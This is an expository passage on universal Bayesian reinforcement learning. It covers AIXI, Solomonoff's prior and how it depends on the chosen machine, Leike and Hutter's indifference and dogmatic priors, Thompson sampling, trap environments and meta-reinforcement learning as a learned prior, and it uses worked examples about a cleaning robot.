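*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) stresses that whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", the urn's original priors would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is always 1/3 and the other balls can divide in any way. A reinforcement learning agent often decides what to observe next, so its designer has to choose a set that allows for every order of announcements the agent's actions could produce.

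## Which weights to use, and whether they lead to good results

An agent needs initial weights before it can revise them by conditioning. The axioms allow any initial weights, even a weight of 1 on a false environment. If the cleaning robot is certain of a dusty landing but finds thin dust instead, it sees a reward of 1, which it had given probability 0. The updating formula then divides zero by zero, so the robot's new weights are undefined.

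Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that rationality and time consistency leave the initial beliefs open. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, they add the principles of computability and indifference, which together lead to a definite agent.

### Indifference depends on a code

Computability requires the agent to state its prediction as a program for a chosen reference machine, so the alternatives it weighs are programs. Indifference requires its initial choice between programs to depend only on their lengths and the rewards at stake. With two alternatives, an indifferent agent accepts any bet whose two rewards have a positive sum, which means it gives each a probability of 1/2.

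With three alternatives, the result depends on how we describe them. Suppose a closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code uses the digits 0 and 1. Its first digit says whether the object is a vegetable or a fruit, and a fruit needs another digit to say which. Another code has an alphabet of three letters and gives each object its own letter. An agent that is indifferent at every choice of digit or letter gets these weights:

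| Object | Binary code | Weight | Three-letter code | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0 | 1/2 | a | 1/3 |
| Apple | 10 | 1/4 | b | 1/3 |
| Orange | 11 | 1/4 | c | 1/3 |

A bet that gains 3 for a carrot and loses 2 for either fruit has an expected value of 0.5 under the binary code and −1/3 under the three-letter code. So two agents can both be indifferent and still disagree about whether to accept the bet.

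For any binary code, the weight of an alternative $a$ is

$$w_a = \sum_{c \text{ codes for } a} 2^{-\text{length}(c)}.$$

This is the chance of producing one of its code words by tossing a fair coin for each digit. If no code word is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most one.

### Weights from program length

Sunehag and Hutter narrow the choice of code by taking it from a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable interpreter. Each code word is a program that stands for the sequence it prints. Under the resulting weights, known as Solomonoff's prior, a sequence with a 10-bit program has a weight of at least 1/1,024, while one whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a very small weight.

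The same method works for programs that respond to an agent's actions. If $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for environment $\nu$, the weight on $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. AIXI is the agent that starts with these weights, conditions them on its history, and chooses the policy with the highest weighted reward.

Changing the universal machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor. Suppose an interpreter for machine B takes 20 bits on machine A. Any program for B then becomes a program for A that is 20 bits longer, so A gives every sequence at least $2^{-20}$ times the weight that B gives it. The same argument works in the other direction, using the length of an interpreter for A that runs on B.

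Such a factor does limited harm in prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that when an agent uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors it makes is at most a constant multiple of $K$, the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Using a different machine adds only a constant to this bound. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can learn from every error.

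An agent that acts may lose much more. Suppose that, for the cleaning robot's houses, the shortest program is 3 bits long for the dusty landing and 5 bits long for each of thin dust and the open stairwell. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and Look beats Try by 30 to 29.83. On a machine where the two longer programs are each one bit longer, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Try then beats Look by 33.9 to 32.4, so this one-bit change makes the robot risk the stairwell.

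*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. Leike and Hutter reject this, showing that some universal machines make AIXI behave extremely badly, so it has no counterpart to the constant bound for prediction.

### A prior that makes every policy equal

Their *indifference prior* concerns an agent with a fixed lifetime, and is unrelated to the indifference principle. Suppose the agent will press one of two buttons once. We build a new machine whose programs start with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program. If it is 1, the machine swaps left and right first. Every environment in which the left button gives a reward now has a mirror image, with equal weight, in which the right button gives that reward,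 so the two buttons have the same expected reward.

For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the machine reads $m$ extra bits and uses one at each step. The rewards, averaged over all possible strings of extra bits, don't depend on the actions. Every policy then has the same weighted reward, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

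### A prior that enforces a policy

The *dogmatic prior* does more harm and needs no fixed lifetime. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and scale values so that the highest reward forever is worth 1. Start with AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as staying in the kitchen. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 from then on. For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the new mixture is

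$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every computable environment still has a positive weight.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Scaled to sum to one, its weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\xi$. If it continues with $\pi$, it expects the same rewards from both, so continuing is worth whatever $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$. If it deviates, it expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$. Deviating is therefore worth at most

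$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon,$$

and the agent keeps to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a robot that expects an average reward of 0.02 in the kitchen will stay there, even if the landing would pay 1 at every step.

Experience doesn't correct this prior. Conditioning shifts weight towards environments that predicted the observations better. But $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions about everything the agent sees while it follows $\pi$, so the ratio of their weights stays at 100 to 1 forever. A single positive reward after a deviation would refute $\nu$, but the agent never deviates.

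In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent averages 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. Similarly, the prior can keep an agent pulling any slot machine that pays something.

The construction also affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its weighted reward over all computable environments. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses the original weights. A policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure takes its weights from a suitable dogmatic prior instead.

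The constant factor between the two priors need not be large. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the new prior divides the original weights by at most 200, which is equivalent to making every program less than 8 bits longer. In his thesis, Leike extends the result to classes that don't contain the mixture $\xi$. He pairs each environment with a second one that behaves the same under $\pi$ but punishes any deviation, then moves most of the first environment's weight to the second.

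### Natural machines, several machines, and sampling

One reply is that designers should use only natural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how likely they are to simulate one another, judged by the lengths of the interpreters they need, but no such distribution exists. A designer could instead require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but would then have to choose the reference machine.

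A designer could also use several machines at once. Averaging their priors weakens a dogmatic threat without removing it. If we average $\xi$ and $\xi'$ equally, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the punishing environment has about a third of the weight. The agent then deviates only if the alternative offers roughly one and a half times as much reward as $\pi$. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) proposed optimistic agents, which judge each policy by the prior that favors it most, so a single prior without the threat is enough to cancel the threat. But this optimism can also make an agent ignore a true warning, as the cleaning robot did when it chose Try.

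In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that if the true environment belongs to the agent's countable class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero.

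With the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each draw has about a 1 percent chance of selecting an environment other than $\nu$. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 draws is about 63 percent. If the selected environment's best policy departs from $\pi$, the agent tests the threat, and any later reward disproves it.

The agent has to follow each sampled policy long enough. On the line of six states, it takes five steps to reach the end, so an agent that drew a new environment at every step might keep turning back. Leike and colleagues have the agent follow each policy for an *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 0.1, this is 22 steps. Their algorithm lowers the fraction over time, which lengthens the horizon.

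The strict axioms imply choosing the policy with the highest weighted reward, which a Thompson sampler doesn't do. By its own weights, testing the dogmatic threat has a lower expected reward than obeying it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter also describe BayesExp in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. This agent maximizes weighted reward except when the expected information from a period of exploration is high enough. Sunehag and Hutter consider BayesExp irrational even by their weaker axioms. Leike and Hutter object that it must sometimes take actions that, by its own weights, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

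Thompson sampling has a similar problem, because any trap might contain a hidden treasure. Leike and colleagues conclude that in general an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to become asymptotically optimal. An agent in a trap counts as optimal, like the robot in the stairwell. The guarantee is more useful if the agent can recover from its mistakes, because then, with a suitable discount function, its average loss per step compared with the best policy tends to zero.

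### When the highest weighted reward is good enough

An agent that maximizes weighted reward will eventually do nearly as well as possible in the true environment under two conditions. It must give that environment a positive weight, and there must be policies that eventually do nearly as well as possible in every environment in its class. The second condition excludes classes whose environments permanently require conflicting behavior. Hutter calls such policies *self-optimizing* and proves that if they exist, the policy with the highest weighted reward is self-optimizing too.

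Theorem 30 in Sunehag and Hutter's 2011 axioms paper is a version of this result for *skill*, the remaining reward divided by the best remaining reward. $W^\pi_{\nu,k}$ is the skill of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ from step $k$. Let $p_{\nu,k}$ be the agent's weight on $\nu$ at that step, and let $\pi^p$ be the agent's policy, which maximizes weighted skill. The theorem assumes that there are policies $\pi_k$ whose skill approaches 1 in every environment that the history doesn't contradict.

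The proof starts with the weighted average of these policies' shortfalls:

$$\Delta_k = \sum_\nu p_{\nu,k}\left(1 - W^{\pi_k}_{\nu,k}\right).$$

Each shortfall tends to zero and is never more than 1. A finite number of environments have almost all the weight, so $\Delta_k$ tends to zero as well. The agent maximizes weighted skill, so its own average shortfall is at most $\Delta_k$. The true environment $\mu$ contributes only one term to that average, and no term is negative, which gives

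$$p_{\mu,k}\left(1 - W^{\pi^p}_{\mu,k}\right) \le \Delta_k.$$

The agent only removes contradicted environments and rescales the weights of the rest, so the weight on $\mu$ never falls below its initial value. Dividing by this weight shows that the agent's skill in $\mu$ approaches 1.

For example, if the weight on $\mu$ is 0.05 and $\Delta_k$ is 0.001, the agent's shortfall is at most 0.02. The bound is much weaker for AIXI. If the shortest program for the true environment has 100 bits, the bound is about $10^{30}\Delta_k$. The theorem guarantees eventual success, but the bound may not be useful for an extremely long time.

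Sunehag and Hutter write that the environments can be stochastic, but their weights change only when an observation is impossible in some environment. Suppose that in one environment the left button gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.1, and that these probabilities are reversed in the other. Every history is possible in both environments, so the weights never change. An agent that gives the first environment weight 0.6 and the second 0.4, and recalculates at every step, will press left forever, even if right is better. A policy that counted the rewards from each button would soon find the better one.

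Hutter's version avoids this by updating the weights with Bayes' rule. The weight on the true environment can then fall, so the proof must show that it doesn't fall to zero. Hutter considers the ratio of the history's probability under the mixture to its probability under the true environment. In the true environment, the expected value of this ratio never rises from one step to the next. A standard theorem on such sequences implies that the ratio approaches a finite limit with probability one, so the weight on the true environment stays above some positive number.

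Hutter's main example of a suitable class is the *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. Over a run of $m$ steps, an agent can act at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy for its estimate. In a run of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1 percent. The error in its estimates shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, so it is also on the order of 1 percent. The average loss per step then shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$.

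With discounting, the agent must also look further ahead as it gets older. Hutter's example is a discount of $1/k^2$ at step $k$. After 1,000 steps, about half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000. With a geometric discount of 0.9, half of the remaining weight always lies in the next seven steps, so the agent may never find exploration worthwhile. Leike and Hutter note that for ergodic processes with a growing horizon, the agent eventually does well even with a dogmatic reweighting of the prior.

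### Heaven and hell

The class of all computable environments fails Hutter's condition because it contains both versions of his heaven-and-hell example. In one, the left door leads to heaven and the right door to hell, and in the other the doors are swapped. The agent must choose a door without knowing which version it is in.

If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, the two policies have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An agent that maximizes weighted reward picks the door it considers more likely to lead to heaven, but no prior makes it choose correctly in both environments. Choosing by coin toss guarantees an expected value of only 1/2. With 100 doors and one heaven, the best possible guarantee is 1/100, because every policy opens some door with probability at most 1/100, and heaven may be behind that door.

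The agent can't go back, so later learning can't help, and no agent can be sure of doing well in every such environment. A designer can exclude these environments from the class, but the agent could still encounter one.

### When the true environment is not in the class

A designer who limits the class of environments for practical reasons may leave out the true one. Aslanides and colleagues tested their agents on square grids of tiles, where a dispenser on some tile gives reward with a fixed probability. A $6 \times 6$ grid with only two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many to list. In one of their models, the agent therefore takes the layout as known and considers only where the dispenser might be, which leaves 36 environments. If a wall were not where the agent assumes, none of the 36 would be correct. Another of their models keeps separate probabilities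 for each tile, which covers many more grids with little computation.

If all the environments the agent considers are deterministic and none is correct, its history may eventually contradict every one. If they involve chance, the agent can become confident of a false environment without seeing anything that environment rules out. Suppose a machine pays out with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.3, with equal weights. It watches 100 free plays, and 60 pay out. That record is about 150,000 times as probable under 0.3 as under 0.9, so the agent becomes almost certain that the machine pays out 30 percent of the time. If a play costs 0.5 and a payout is worth 1, the agent then refuses to play, although each play would gain 0.1 on average.

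Sunehag and Hutter call a decision maker *universal* for a class of environments if the probability it gives to any history those environments can produce never falls below some positive number, however long the history gets. This requires only that the mixture predict well enough, which it can do even if none of its members is the true environment.

### Training tasks as a prior

Many designers of learning agents never write down a prior. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, they train one agent on many different tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. If a fraction $w_\nu$ of the training tasks come from environment $\nu$, a policy's average reward in training is $\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$. Training that maximizes this average therefore uses the task frequencies as weights.

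For example, if 500 of 1,000 simulated houses have a dusty landing, 450 have thin dust and 50 have an open stairwell, training favors Try, just as weights of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 did. Unlike a real robot, the simulated one can fall down the stairs many times and still learn from it.

The training tasks also determine how the agent learns after training. Suppose it has seen a button give a reward on three of four presses. If the training buttons had reward probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Bayesian estimate of the probability that the next press gives a reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. If half of the training buttons gave a reward with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the estimate is about 0.89.

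A trained network only approximates these calculations. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares trained agents with Bayesian solutions on tasks simple enough to solve exactly, including a choice between two slot machines. Earlier work had found that such agents' policies approached the Bayesian ones, but their internal states didn't match the Bayesian beliefs. A network might, for example, store the order of the payouts when only their number matters. Adding modules that predict future observations brought the internal states closer to the exact beliefs on the slot machine task. The comparison covered at least five training runs and tested differences between the trained models at the 5 percent significance level.

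de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, found that agents that represent the current task by a single best guess are overconfident. They added an estimate of uncertainty without changing the basic network, and the resulting agents performed about as well as more complex ones with many more parameters. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) presents a method for recovering the prior that a trained transformer has actually absorbed, which may differ from the distribution its designers used.

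Another way to get a prior is to estimate it from earlier tasks. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) does this for Thompson sampling, assuming that the optimal action values in related tasks vary around a common average. It compares this learner with one that knows the prior from the start.

The real environment may still be rare in training or missing from it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses the training distribution as its prior and treats any mismatch with the tasks the agent later faces as a separate source of bias. It also notes that the network that predicts the environment can become less reliable even when the tasks match. The network learns from data collected by an earlier policy, and as the agent's own policy improves, the agent may reach situations that the earlier policy rarely visited.
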